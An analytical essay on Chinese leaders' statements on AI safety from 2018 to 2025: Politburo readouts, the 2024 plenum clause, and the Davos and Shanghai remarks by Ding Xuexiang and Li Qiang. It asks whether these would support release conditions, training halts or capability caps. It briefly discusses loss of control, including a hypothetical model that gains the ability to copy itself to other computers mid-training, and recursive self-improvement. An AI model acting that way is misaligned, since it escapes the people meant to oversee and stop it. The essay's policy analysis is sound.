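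The quotation is about AI, although some of those who doubted its importance suspected that it was about the economy in general. The sentence begins with the use of AI to promote "high-quality development". According to the sentence, officials should recognise the unforeseeable risks of a disruptive technology and learn from past cases of "development first, governance later". They should instead develop and govern at the same time (边发展、边治理), looking for loopholes and blind spots in each disruptive innovation and dealing with them promptly.

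That formula rules out waiting for harm before writing rules, but it does not provide for delaying development until they are ready. The same answer also calls AI an important engine of growth. If a laboratory were about to train a model that nobody knew how to control, an official could cite the guide's demand for "forward-looking prevention" as a reason to intervene, but the laboratory could cite the rest of the paragraph to argue against intervention.

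The first reason the guide gives for supervision is the breakthrough in general-purpose AI, such as large models and generative AI. The harms it names are changes in employment, damage to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy, challenges to the norms of international relations, and effects on economic security and social stability. But it doesn't mention AI-designed weapons or systems that escape human control. Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI came years later, in his speech at the World AI Conference, according to DigiChina's *Forum*.

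The last part of the answer, on diplomacy, cites American safety standards, EU rules and Britain's safety summit as signs that every country now takes AI regulation seriously, and says that China should help lead global governance. It also opposes "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), Washington's phrase for tight controls on a few key technologies. So at least part of the case for domestic supervision of AI was that it would help China shape international rules.

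### From supervision to restraint

The Economist drew the strongest conclusions of the foreign commentators in 2024. It called the plenum Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the fears of AI "doomers" seriously, and thought new restrictions on AI research might follow. It also described the clause as a reference to AI's potential to endanger humans, which is a plausible interpretation of the list in item 51 but is not stated in the text. Ng was more cautious, counting the clause among the strongest public signals of concern among top leaders but saying it remained to be seen how officials would implement it. Sheehan judged that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

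The decision leaves open nearly everything that would make the system limit AI capabilities. The Central Committee did not name an agency to run it, set a threshold of size or computing power, or distinguish frontier AI from a program that sorts job applications. It did not say whether supervision would begin when a company trains a model, when it releases one, or only when something goes wrong. It also did not say what a supervisor could do about a model that failed a test.

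Officials normally work out such details later, but the drafters did specify limits in the same text's chapter on the environment. They called for mandatory limits on water use, control of total carbon emissions and a better cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit. They also wanted supervision of fixed sources of pollution to centre on emissions permits. These clauses don't contain numbers either, but they do call for a cap or a permit, which the AI clause doesn't. The AI clause is therefore no evidence that the leadership wanted a cap on AI. It doesn't show that the leadership had ruled one out either, since they may never have discussed it.

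The other subjects in item 51 suggest what the system might become. Governments commonly require approval before a company sells a new drug, and they close mines and factories that inspectors find unsafe. If officials modelled AI supervision on those fields, the result could be stronger release conditions and perhaps a conditional halt. A capability ceiling would be a much bigger step, since inspectors who close a dangerous mine do not usually restrict how much coal the whole industry may dig.

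Early Chinese interpretations of the decision combined supervision of AI with further development. On 12 August 2024, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration, told Xinhua what the decision meant for governing the internet. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, his first aim for AI was stronger Chinese models and more computing capacity, followed by wider use across industries. He also wanted to develop standards to maintain safety "bottom lines", or minimum requirements. Zhuang was talking mainly about his own agency's field, and other bodies may have had other priorities. But his agency was the most likely to run much of the new system, and he presented more capable models as part of carrying out the decision.

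Zhang and Li, two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, went further and argued that the system was necessary for managing AI's risks and would also remove institutional constraints and release new sources of growth. The argument is reasonable, because companies often invest more readily once they know the rules. It also shows that a loyal Chinese reader could easily support the system without expecting it to slow anything down.

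Only later evidence, starting with a voluntary risk framework in September 2024, can show what officials built under the clause. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that, well after the plenum, a senior Chinese legal scholar was still arguing that the central government should have the authority to pause the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks. This suggests that the July 2024 decision had not settled the question.

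## The Politburo on AI, from the 2018 study session to April 2025

On 25 April 2025, nine months after the plenum, Xi spoke to the Politburo about AI at a collective study session. The Politburo had held only one earlier session on the subject, on 31 October 2018. In April 2023, it addressed AI and its risks in a single sentence at a meeting on the economy. Much of what Xi said about risk in 2025 repeats what he said in 2018, so finding the new parts requires comparing the readouts.

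Party staff choose the lecturer for each study session and work on the talk until it fits the leader's priorities, according to an anonymous author in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology. One professor said that his 2013 lecture took more than three months to prepare, and there can be as many as three rehearsals. Xi's speech after the lecture therefore mostly broadcasts views he already holds. Policy sometimes follows, though slowly. In 2021 the industry ministry's guidance on blockchain quoted his remarks from a 2019 session on the technology.

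### October 2018: two sentences on risk

The 2018 session covered the state of AI and its trends. The State Council had published a national AI development plan the year before, and the lecturer, Gao Wen of Peking University, sat on the committee that advised on carrying it out. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the readout, Xi linked AI to whether China could seize the opportunities of a new industrial revolution. He urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" ahead of the technical frontier, and said he wanted critical technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands".

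In the readout, Xi's speech takes up four long paragraphs, and risk comes up near the end of the last one, after education, medicine, elder care and smart cities. Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", of which he gave no examples, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also wanted more research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems, and better laws and ethical principles.

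In 2021, Gao co-wrote a paper on technical countermeasures to the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that could match people at most mental work. ChinaTalk treats the paper as a sign that Xi picks experts who take the dangers seriously. But Gao co-wrote it three years after the lecture, and the readout does not indicate that he raised the subject with the Politburo.

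### April 2023: general AI at a meeting on the economy

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo held one of its regular meetings on the economy. According to Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), the Politburo asked officials to treat artificial general intelligence as important, create good conditions for innovation and "ward off risks". The request immediately followed a sentence on electric cars in a passage on industrial policy. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, identified the readout as the Politburo's first to promote general AI.

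The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a much broader category that includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. Heide notes that the state-run *Economic Daily*, quoting the Politburo's statement, defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition seems closer to AGI but doesn't rule out the broader meaning.

South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported that China's leaders had publicly voiced concerns about AGI. That is probably too strong a reading of a few words. Warding off risks is a routine phrase in these readouts, and the Politburo used similar language at the same meeting before turning to housing and local government debt. The caution still matters because the Politburo attached it to its first endorsement of the technology, but outsiders could not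 tell which risk it meant.

Beijing's city government turned the sentence into specific measures within weeks. The measures Heide describes mostly aimed to get more computing power and data to developers of large models, partly through a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre. The city also wanted independent bodies to develop ways of testing models, and researchers to work on "intent alignment", or getting a model to do what people intend. Models able to influence public opinion on a large scale would have to pass a security assessment by regulators. That assessment could be a condition for releasing a model, but none of the measures Heide describes would stop a laboratory from training a stronger one.

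At a meeting on the economy that July, the leaders called for "the safe and sound development of artificial intelligence", again among measures to build up industry, according to China Daily's *Key meeting lays out long-term plan for economic work* (2023).

### April 2025: the lecture and the speech

By the spring of 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released models that impressed foreign specialists, despite more than two years of American chip controls. ChinaTalk suggests that officials responded by starting to prepare the session in January. The timing fits, but this is a guess.

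The official theme was strengthening the development and supervision of AI. The 2018 theme had not included supervision. The Central Committee had used the same Chinese word for it, *jianguan*, in July 2024. Xinhua's editors left supervision out of their headline, which instead mentioned self-reliance, applications and "healthy and orderly" development. Xinhua reported that at a separate meeting on the economy the same day, the Politburo called for faster work on "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through the economy.

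The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, he helped found China's first dedicated AI research institute there in 1986 and later started a national competition for self-driving vehicles. Concordia AI adds that he specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition and has rarely discussed large models in public.

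Xinhua published nothing of what he told the Politburo. ChinaTalk reports that elsewhere he has called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that technology has caused "disasters for humanity" in the past. He has also said that one of the field's three main challenges is to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. He meant this as a goal, although a researcher worried about loss of control might well see such a machine as a danger.

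The organisers probably didn't want a session on frontier AI, since they didn't pick someone who builds it. Xi also spoke only of AI in general, at least in the readout, so he was vaguer about the technology than the Politburo had been in April 2023. But he was evidently following large models, since four days later he visited a Shanghai start-up centre that concentrates on them.

Six paragraphs of the readout cover Xi's speech. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* prints the Chinese text beside an English translation, so readers can measure how much space each subject received.

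| Paragraph | What Xi said | Approximate length in Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where China stands | AI is a strategic technology. China has made a leap but is still weak in basic theory and core technologies. It should advance research, industry and applications, and improve supervision. | 190 |
| 2. Superiority and chips | To get ahead, China needs breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, and its own high-end chips and basic software. It should use AI to change how scientists work. | 110 |
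| 3. Applications | China has plentiful data, a complete industrial system and a huge market. Companies should lead innovation, and the country should build computing infrastructure and share data. | 125 |
| 4. Policy support | The state should help through intellectual property, tax, procurement, access to facilities and finance. Schools should teach AI at every stage, and talented people need better support. | 125 |
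| 5. Risk | AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. China should write rules faster and build systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. | 95 |
| 6. Cooperation | AI can be an "international public good". China should help developing countries build up their abilities and work towards global rules and standards. | 110 |

CSET's English version of the Xinhua report lacks the admission of weakness in the opening paragraph, but Xinhua's official English text, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), includes it. The admission matters for the question of limits because a leader who thinks his country is behind in the basics has a strong reason to hurry.

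The paragraph on cooperation had no counterpart in 2018. ChinaTalk compares Xi's "international public good" with the work of Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University and lead author of a report describing AI *safety* as a global public good. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, so his phrase supports spreading the technology but has little to do with protecting other countries from its dangers.

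The paragraph on risk is the shortest of the six, at about an eighth of the text. The share rises to about a fifth with the clause on supervision in the opening paragraph and the sentence on global rules in the last one included. By either count, Xi gave most of his attention to building and using AI.

Counting characters is a crude way to measure priorities. The Central Committee gave AI safety only half a sentence in July 2024, yet officials still have to carry it out. The balance of Xi's speech matters more where two of his aims would conflict. A capability ceiling would directly conflict with his calls to win superiority, master high-end chips and build more computing infrastructure. A release condition would barely affect these goals, and a conditional halt falls somewhere in between. The speech as a whole would therefore give an official good grounds for proposing a release condition,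 some grounds for a halt and almost none for a ceiling.

### The two risk passages compared

| | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the readout | Two sentences late in a paragraph on public services | A paragraph of its own |
| Description of the danger | "potential risks" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| What to protect | The people's interests and national security | Not stated |
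| What to study | Potential risks; legal, ethical and social issues | The "trends and laws of AI development" |
| Rules | Establish and improve laws, institutions and ethical principles | Speed up laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards |
| Practical systems | None named | Technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Aim | "secure, reliable, and controllable" AI | The same three Chinese adjectives |

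The safety passages in the 2018 and April 2025 readouts are almost exactly the same length in English translation, at about 75 words each. The warning takes up a larger share of the 2025 readout mostly because the rest of that readout is much shorter. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina forum on the 2025 session, thought it unusual for such a high-level document to have a whole paragraph on safety. The warning's position and content did change between the two readouts.

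According to Concordia AI, the Chinese government had never before applied the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" to AI. The Chinese is slightly milder than this translation. Xi described the opportunities as 前所未有 (never existing before) and the risks as 前所未遇 (never encountered before). CSET and CSIS translate both as "unprecedented", while Xinhua's official translators rendered the second as "risks and challenges not seen before". Perhaps Xi's speechwriters only wanted to avoid repeating a word, but literally he said that the risks were unfamiliar, not how large they were. This was still stronger than his 2018 statement, which referred to risks that might arise.

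Xi's call for monitoring, warning and response is the more useful new element because it gives ministries something to build. Concordia AI counts it among the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. But Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in two earlier documents, a set of AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and the national emergency plan as revised in February 2025.

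ChinaTalk sees a closer link to AI safety research. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new body meant as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, circulated papers that listed setting "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks among its priorities. The only overlap with Xi's wording is the term "early warning," which emergency planners also use. The two explanations may overlap, since Xue Lan works on AI safety and had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. The wording alone doesn't show that Xi was thinking of catastrophic AI risks, and analysts disagree about how much it changed. In January 2026, Xi applied the same formula to emerging industries in general.

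### What a monitoring, warning and response system could stop

Xi did not explain how the system would work, but emergency planners use similar ones for floods. Gauges measure a river's height, forecasters compare the readings with a danger level, and officials close roads or move people out. For AI, monitoring would mean collecting test results, accident reports and signs of misuse. Early warning would require someone to compare these with a danger level set in advance. The response might be to take a service offline, cut it off from other networks, repair a fault or order the developer to stop.

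Whether such a system could support a conditional halt depends largely on when monitoring starts. Suppose a company trains a model for 12 weeks and releases it in week 16, and the model first becomes able to copy itself to other computers in week six. If the company has to test the model during training and report the results, regulators could learn of the danger in week six and, if they have the legal power, order a halt with half the training left.

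If regulators watch only services that are already on the market, they cannot notice anything before week 16, and might not notice until the model has done some damage. If the company has already published the model's weights by then, the regulators' response might come too late to work.

Xi's words fit either arrangement. "Early warning" is the best support for a halt, because a warning is of little use unless somebody acts on it before the harm occurs. "Monitoring" is more ambiguous. The Chinese phrase, 技术监测, can mean monitoring a technology, as in CSET's "technology monitoring", or monitoring by technical means, as in Xinhua's "technical monitoring". The first could include tracking what models learn to do in the laboratory, while the second could mean little more than software that scans chatbots' answers for forbidden content.

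In the readout, Xi did not give anyone access to laboratories, define a danger level or create a power to stop training, all of which a conditional halt would need. Wagner and Zhou doubted that the speech would even speed up work on technical standards much, because the agencies responsible already had detailed work plans. A ministry could plausibly claim to have done what Xi asked by setting up an AI incident database and an on-call response team, which would be far easier than inspecting a company's training runs.

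## Ding Xuexiang's braking system and other speeches abroad

On 21 January 2025, three months before Xi's speech to the Politburo, Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos that AI needs brakes. Donald Trump had begun his second term as US president the day before, and Bela, Chen and colleagues noted in *Ding warns Davos AI can be 'Ali Baba's cave' or Pandora's box* that Ding was the first senior Chinese leader to address foreign concerns about China since then. Ding is a vice premier. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, he also heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which makes him China's top official for science and technology.

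### The speech and the answer

Ding's speech contains no warning about AI and doesn't mention brakes. In the prepared text, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), he described AI as a "flourishing" technology and urged countries to seize its opportunities. He worried that the AI gap between rich and poor countries was widening, and wanted to help developing countries build AI infrastructure. The global challenges he listed were climate change, food security and energy security. He praised three of Xi's global initiatives but left out the one on AI, although the Foreign Ministry had grouped it with those three in 2023. The forum's transcript, *Davos 2025* (Ding, 2025), matches the prepared text.

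Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, then asked him how AI and other innovations could better serve humanity. Ding probably knew the question in advance. The Chinese government also published a separate English readout of his answer the next day, which it is unlikely to have done if he had misspoken. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, is a copy of that readout.

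Ding began with China's scientific cooperation with more than 160 countries. He then made the comparison with driving, after saying that AI could spur development but also become a source of risk. He said that China was developing AI mainly to transform its economy and improve its people's lives, that it already had strong rules in place, and that it would not compete excessively. He finished by calling for global rules made through the UN.

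Cao (2025) reported the answer for China Daily in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, and Geopolitechs and Concordia AI each published an English translation. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025) omits both the braking system comparison and the promise about competition.

| Version | When a driver can't safely speed up | What China will not engage in | What countries must avoid |
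|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai | When "not sure the brake is functional" | "excessive international competition" | "disorderly competition" |
| Cao | When "we don't have control over the brakes system" | "excessive competition" | Competition "without order or regulation" |
| Geopolitechs | When "the braking system is not well controlled" | "unrestrained international competition" | "uncontrolled competition" |
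| Concordia AI | When "the braking system isn't under control" | "reckless international competition" | "disorderly competition" |
| Xinhua | Left out | Left out | "disorderly competition" |

In the official version, the driver has to know that the brakes work, while in the other three, somebody has to control them. The difference hardly matters for a car, but it could matter for AI, because a company might have a working off switch that no regulator can make it use.

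Another difference between the translations is less noticed but more relevant to limits. In the official translation, just before the comparison, Ding says that China tries to "keep innovation from going astray", which concerns its direction. In the Geopolitechs translation, he calls for the "right degree" of innovation, which suggests that there could be too much. If that is closer to what he meant, it is the nearest he came to the idea of a limit, though he didn't indicate what the right degree would be.

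### What the brakes are for

Ding argues for good brakes because they allow speed. Drivers who aren't sure of their brakes don't dare press the accelerator. Concordia AI takes him to be rejecting the idea that safety and development contradict each other. That seems right, and his argument goes a little further than the official formula of giving the two equal weight, because it explains how safety can help development. The argument is no help when the two do conflict, for instance when three more months of testing would let a competitor release its model first.

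Ding's braking comparison best fits conditions on releasing a model. A developer might have to test a model before offering it to the public, much as a careful driver checks the brakes before joining the motorway.

The braking comparison also gives some support to a conditional halt. Brakes are useless if nobody presses them, so anyone who accepts the comparison has to accept that stopping is sometimes right. But Ding didn't say who the driver was or what should make the driver brake. If the driver is the company, it decides when to stop, but if the driver is the state, officials would need the legal power to halt a training run.

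Taken strictly, the remark could justify halting the training of stronger AI models until laboratories meet a demanding standard. If nobody should speed up without being sure of the brakes, a laboratory shouldn't train a stronger model until it can show that it would be able to stop or correct it. Having controlled the previous model wouldn't be enough. A car needs about four times the distance to brake when its speed doubles, and methods that work on today's models might similarly fail on more capable ones. The laboratory would have to test its methods again before each increase in capability.

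Ding probably didn't mean anything so strict, since he was describing a driver's confidence, not proposing a rule. He also said that China had already put in place "robust regulatory systems, institutions and measures" and was confident of managing AI well. If those measures already work, his comparison becomes an argument for developing AI faster.

Six months before Ding's Davos speech, the Central Committee had told Chinese officials that an AI safety supervision system still had to be set up, in a decision Ding helped draft. Three months after the speech, Xi told the Politburo to write rules faster. Ding may have been thinking of the existing rules on algorithms and chatbots, which are fairly strict, but he still made China's braking system sound more complete to foreigners than the leadership did to its own ministries.

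Nothing in Ding's remark supports a capability ceiling. In his analogy, a ceiling would be a speed limit, which applies to every car however good its brakes are, and he didn't mention one. An omission from a short answer is weak evidence, but his reasoning also counts against a fixed ceiling, because a driver with better brakes can safely go faster.

### The race between countries

Ding's comparison involves only one car, so it doesn't address racing, where a driver who stops to check the brakes may lose to one who doesn't. He addressed that problem separately, warning that disorderly competition between countries would turn into a "gray rhino", a term for an obvious and likely danger that people ignore.

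Concordia AI considers this the most important part of the answer. It found that nobody had previously applied either "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" to the international rivalry over AI. It adds that top Chinese officials have rarely called specific risks gray rhinos, and that when they did so in finance, government action tended to accompany the label. That precedent is useful but weak, because Beijing can't order American companies to slow down the way it can order Chinese banks to lend less. Ding had also just said that China itself would not compete to excess, so his warning was aimed mostly at other countries. Concordia AI notes that the warning was consistent with China's usual criticism of American export controls.

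In *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025), the consultancy Trivium China was less impressed. It thought that Ding was restating existing positions and that his unspoken message was that China is not the United States. The two assessments are compatible, since a speaker can use new words for an old position. Ding spoke the day after a change of president in Washington, which was a good time to draw a contrast.

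The promise not to engage in excessive competition is the only part of the answer that would restrict China's own behaviour. It would be valuable if anyone could tell when China had broken it, but Ding didn't define "excessive", and a government that is behind can describe almost any effort as catching up.

Ding was more specific about who should make the rules. He wanted all countries to agree on "strong and effective" rules, with the UN at the centre, and cited the UN's record on nuclear safety and biosecurity. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which reports to the UN, sends inspectors to check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, but the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. Ding didn't say which model he would prefer for AI.

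He said that with rules like these, AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than "Pandora's box". Both the South China Morning Post and China Daily led their reports with this line. China Daily's reporter described the box as full of "uncontrollable risks", but that phrase isn't in the official readout. The Pandora's box comparison doesn't fit well with the one about brakes, because a driver can brake at any point on the road, while nobody in the myth could put back what had escaped. If Ding thought some AI systems were like the box, he had a reason to want a limit that applied before anyone built them. He probably just wanted a vivid way to say that AI could turn out well or badly.

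### How people who want cooperation quote him

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, answered Americans who argue that the United States needn't care about AI safety because China doesn't. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, an article for Time magazine, he quoted Ding's whole sentence, on both the brakes and the accelerator, and took its lesson to be that "true speed requires control". He also regretted that the two governments had not met to discuss AI's risks since May 2024.

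This is a fair use of the remark, because governments that want to develop AI quickly but safely can still usefully discuss safety measures with each other. Tse goes further when he writes that Chinese leaders see safety as a prerequisite and not a constraint. But a prerequisite becomes a constraint if someone can't meet it, and Ding did not say whether China would wait in that case.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a different part of the answer. MIRI is an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, and the memo collects Chinese statements in favour of coordination. It quotes Ding from a video of the event, presumably in the live interpreter's English, warning against "reckless competition among countries" and offering to help write rules under the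 UN. It omits his remarks about the brakes and the accelerator and his confidence in China's existing regulation, so he sounds more worried in the memo than he did at Davos. The passage supports MIRI's claim that China is willing to coordinate, but it shows no willingness to halt AI development.

The same memo includes a quotation that better supports the idea of a conditional halt. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that humanity must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He presented stopping as something people might need to do for its own sake, without tying it to faster development. But an ambassador ranks far below Ding, and the Initiative that Xi announced three months later included human control but no stop button.

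### Li Qiang's red line

A year before Ding, Premier Li Qiang also made his strongest remarks on AI in conversation with Schwab. In his prepared address at Davos on 16 January 2024 (Li, 2024, *Davos 2024*), he mentioned AI only once, in a list of technologies that China was putting to use more quickly. Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) reported him saying in that conversation that people must control machines, not the other way round, and that AI development must have a red line.

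Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted Li as calling for "a red line that must not be crossed" and attributed the words to a speech, but they aren't in the published text of his address. He almost certainly said them in the exchange with Schwab that followed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) listed AI governance among the subjects Schwab raised there, and Trivium China's *LQ on AI at WEF* (2024) also directed readers to that exchange.

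The ministry's readout leaves out both the red line and the remark about people controlling machines. In it, Li says that people should guide AI in a direction that helps human civilisation progress, which closely matches the sentence just before the red line in the press reports. The ministry's staff summarised the whole exchange in one sentence, so they may have left the other remarks out for lack of space. But the omission means that Li's red line has less official standing than Ding's remark about brakes, which the government chose to publish.

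Li's red line sounds more restrictive than Ding's braking system. Nobody may cross it, however good their safety measures are, and Li applied it to developing AI as well as using it. But he didn't say where the line was, so his words fit a limit on how AI is used, a halt until certain conditions are met, or a cap on AI's capabilities equally well.

### Stock phrases in Paris and Shanghai

Three weeks after Davos, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He is a member of the Politburo but not of its Standing Committee, so he ranks below Ding. However, he went on Xi's behalf, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025). China had sent only a vice minister to the first summit, at Bletchley Park.

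China's State Council (2025) summarised Zhang's message in Paris as a wish to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements". China Daily highlighted his calls for AI for good, cooperation on innovation, inclusiveness and better global governance. Concordia AI, which had strongly emphasised the gray rhino, reported nothing like it from Zhang. Ding's warning about disorderly competition does not appear in these accounts, although Paris would have been an obvious place to repeat it if it had been a new official line.

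China also signed the summit's final statement, along with more than 60 other signatories, while the United States and Britain did not. Signing looked cooperative and required very little of China. According to Concordia AI, the statement mainly promoted AI development, and the summit produced no concrete safety protocols.

Li's next big opportunity was his speech to many foreign guests at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had called the conference an early test of how seriously China's top leaders would engage with frontier AI safety, and whether concrete commitments would follow. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported that Li, speaking a few days after Trump had published a plan for light regulation, wanted countries to weigh AI's development against its security risks.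 Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reported that he also asked for global rules to be agreed soon, with broad consensus.

Li also called AI a new engine for growth (Reuters, 2025) and an international public good (TechNode, 2025), a phrase Xi had used at the Politburo in April. The concrete commitment Li announced was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has no power to restrain frontier models. So he passed the first part of Carnegie's test only in general terms, and his commitment had little to do with the safety of frontier AI.

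These speakers all said that AI should benefit every country and that countries should govern it together. Officials repeat such phrases because the leadership has settled on them, so they are good evidence of Chinese policy, even though they require little of China. The red line, the brakes and the gray rhino each seem to come from a single answer to Schwab. They are much better evidence of what a top leader felt free to say than of what the government had decided to do.

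Part of Ding's answer had a counterpart at home. On 28 February 2025, at a Politburo study session on building a safer China, Xi placed AI safety under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food safety. Concordia AI reports that the session favoured preventing harm in advance in all these areas. But in April Xi called for China to get ahead in AI, and the readout of that speech contains no warning like Ding's about a race between countries.

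## Three readings of the statements

Foreign analysts have drawn three conclusions from these statements. Some think China's leaders are worried about AI and would accept restraint if other countries did. Others think the leaders want safety because it supports growth, so they will regulate what people do with AI but never cap its abilities. Sceptics think the statements are mostly diplomacy, meant to win over developing countries and weaken American export controls. For short, these are the worry, growth and diplomacy readings.

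Few analysts hold any of the three readings without qualification. Much of the evidence that China's leaders are worried about AI comes from Concordia AI's newsletters, but Concordia also gives some of the best reasons to doubt that they are.

### Worry, and restraint if others accept it

One sign that China's leaders are worried about AI is the seniority of the officials who have raised its risks. In a Stanford DigiChina forum on the April 2025 Politburo session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's remarks on risk his most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns up to then. Ten days before the session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay on national security in the Party's main theoretical journal. According to Concordia AI, AI was the only technology he named in a passage on technological change, and he warned that new technologies could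 reshape civilisation and global power structures.

Concordia also saw a hint of concern about loss of control in Chen's essay, because he repeated the slogan that technology should be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". The slogan is weak evidence of that concern, since officials used it for years to mean national control over the technology. In the same passage, Chen accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking others from catching up, which sounds more like a complaint about chip controls.

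Xi has also heard the warnings directly. In its 2024 report on whether he was a "doomer" (someone who thinks unchecked AI threatens humanity's existence), The Economist said that Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, warned him in Beijing in July 2023 about catastrophic risks. In June 2024 Xi wrote to Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, to praise his work on AI. A month later Yao said that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. The letter shows that Yao has kept Xi's favour while holding such views, though not that Xi shares them.

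Sheehan, whose 2024 article is a more guarded version of the worry reading, explains that such scientists matter because Chinese academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy, while company executives have less ability to shape public debate than their American counterparts. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, later co-wrote that an AI able to improve itself would bring catastrophe unless people developed countermeasures. But the experts disagree about urgency. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yao called for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

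Sheehan also found an op-ed in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, that came closer to this worry than the plenum's study guide did. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep large general-purpose models safe and controllable, though an op-ed carries less authority than the guide. Sheehan saw mounting evidence that China shared the concern about extreme risks, but thought its leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States.

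Helen Toner of CSET, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, noted that the Politburo's April 2025 statements omitted topics such as large language models and AGI. Leaders who feared the most capable models would presumably have mentioned them. Toner acknowledged that the Politburo might only have been choosing what to show outsiders. Wagner and Zhou of Concordia AI thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session covered frontier risks, because Chinese standard-setters and security experts increasingly discuss them.

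Later remarks by the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, give their guess a little support. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that in July 2025 he warned that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly makes itself more capable. So the lecturer the Politburo picked did take the danger seriously by that summer, whether or not he mentioned it in April.

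The worry reading also requires that ministries act on the leaders' words, and the evidence for this is better. In February 2025, seven months after the plenum, China released a revised national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. In Concordia AI's view, public safety planners are steadily adopting the plenum's clause, and it expects more concrete measures to follow. It also cites a December 2024 essay by a researcher at a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, who predicted that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years" because the plenum had included it. Tse adds that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, and that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

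These numbers show that officials are active, but a company can comply with many rules without ever testing for catastrophic risks. Concordia AI noted that Alibaba's April 2025 account of its safety work was mostly about compliance with Chinese regulations and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

Ministries also disagreed about what their task was. The Economist reported in 2024 that the industry ministry was telling researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development. As a result, a planned national AI law dropped off the government's agenda. In March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only more research on AI legislation. Those who believe the leaders are worried can fairly reply that the plenum gave officials until 2029 to act.

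The Party also has power over companies and dislikes anything it can't control. Few governments could enforce a limit on AI as easily as China's, which has required developers to register their large language models since 2023. The Party has a motive to do so, too. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that a global catastrophe would harm China's rulers along with everyone else, so they should favour cheap precautions, such as making companies write and follow Western-style safety policies. But this is an argument about what the Party ought to want. The article also predicts that American leaders will discount Li Qiang's speeches on safety until Chinese companies' safety practices catch up with them.

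Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, rejects the assumption that the Party would refuse to develop AGI for fear that it couldn't control it. In the DigiChina forum, she wrote that policymakers appear to tacitly support AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. This seems to be a real weakness in the worry reading, because a Party that trusts its own power to control things may see less need to stop.

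The Party's fear of losing control could also be about the public. In *Technological trade-offs*, a 2026 magazine article, Sheehan says it is hard to know whether the elite worries about the technology itself or about people's anxiety over it. A state think tank found that the share of workers who worried that AI might replace their jobs rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Leaders troubled by that figure would have more reason to slow layoffs than to slow the training of AI models.

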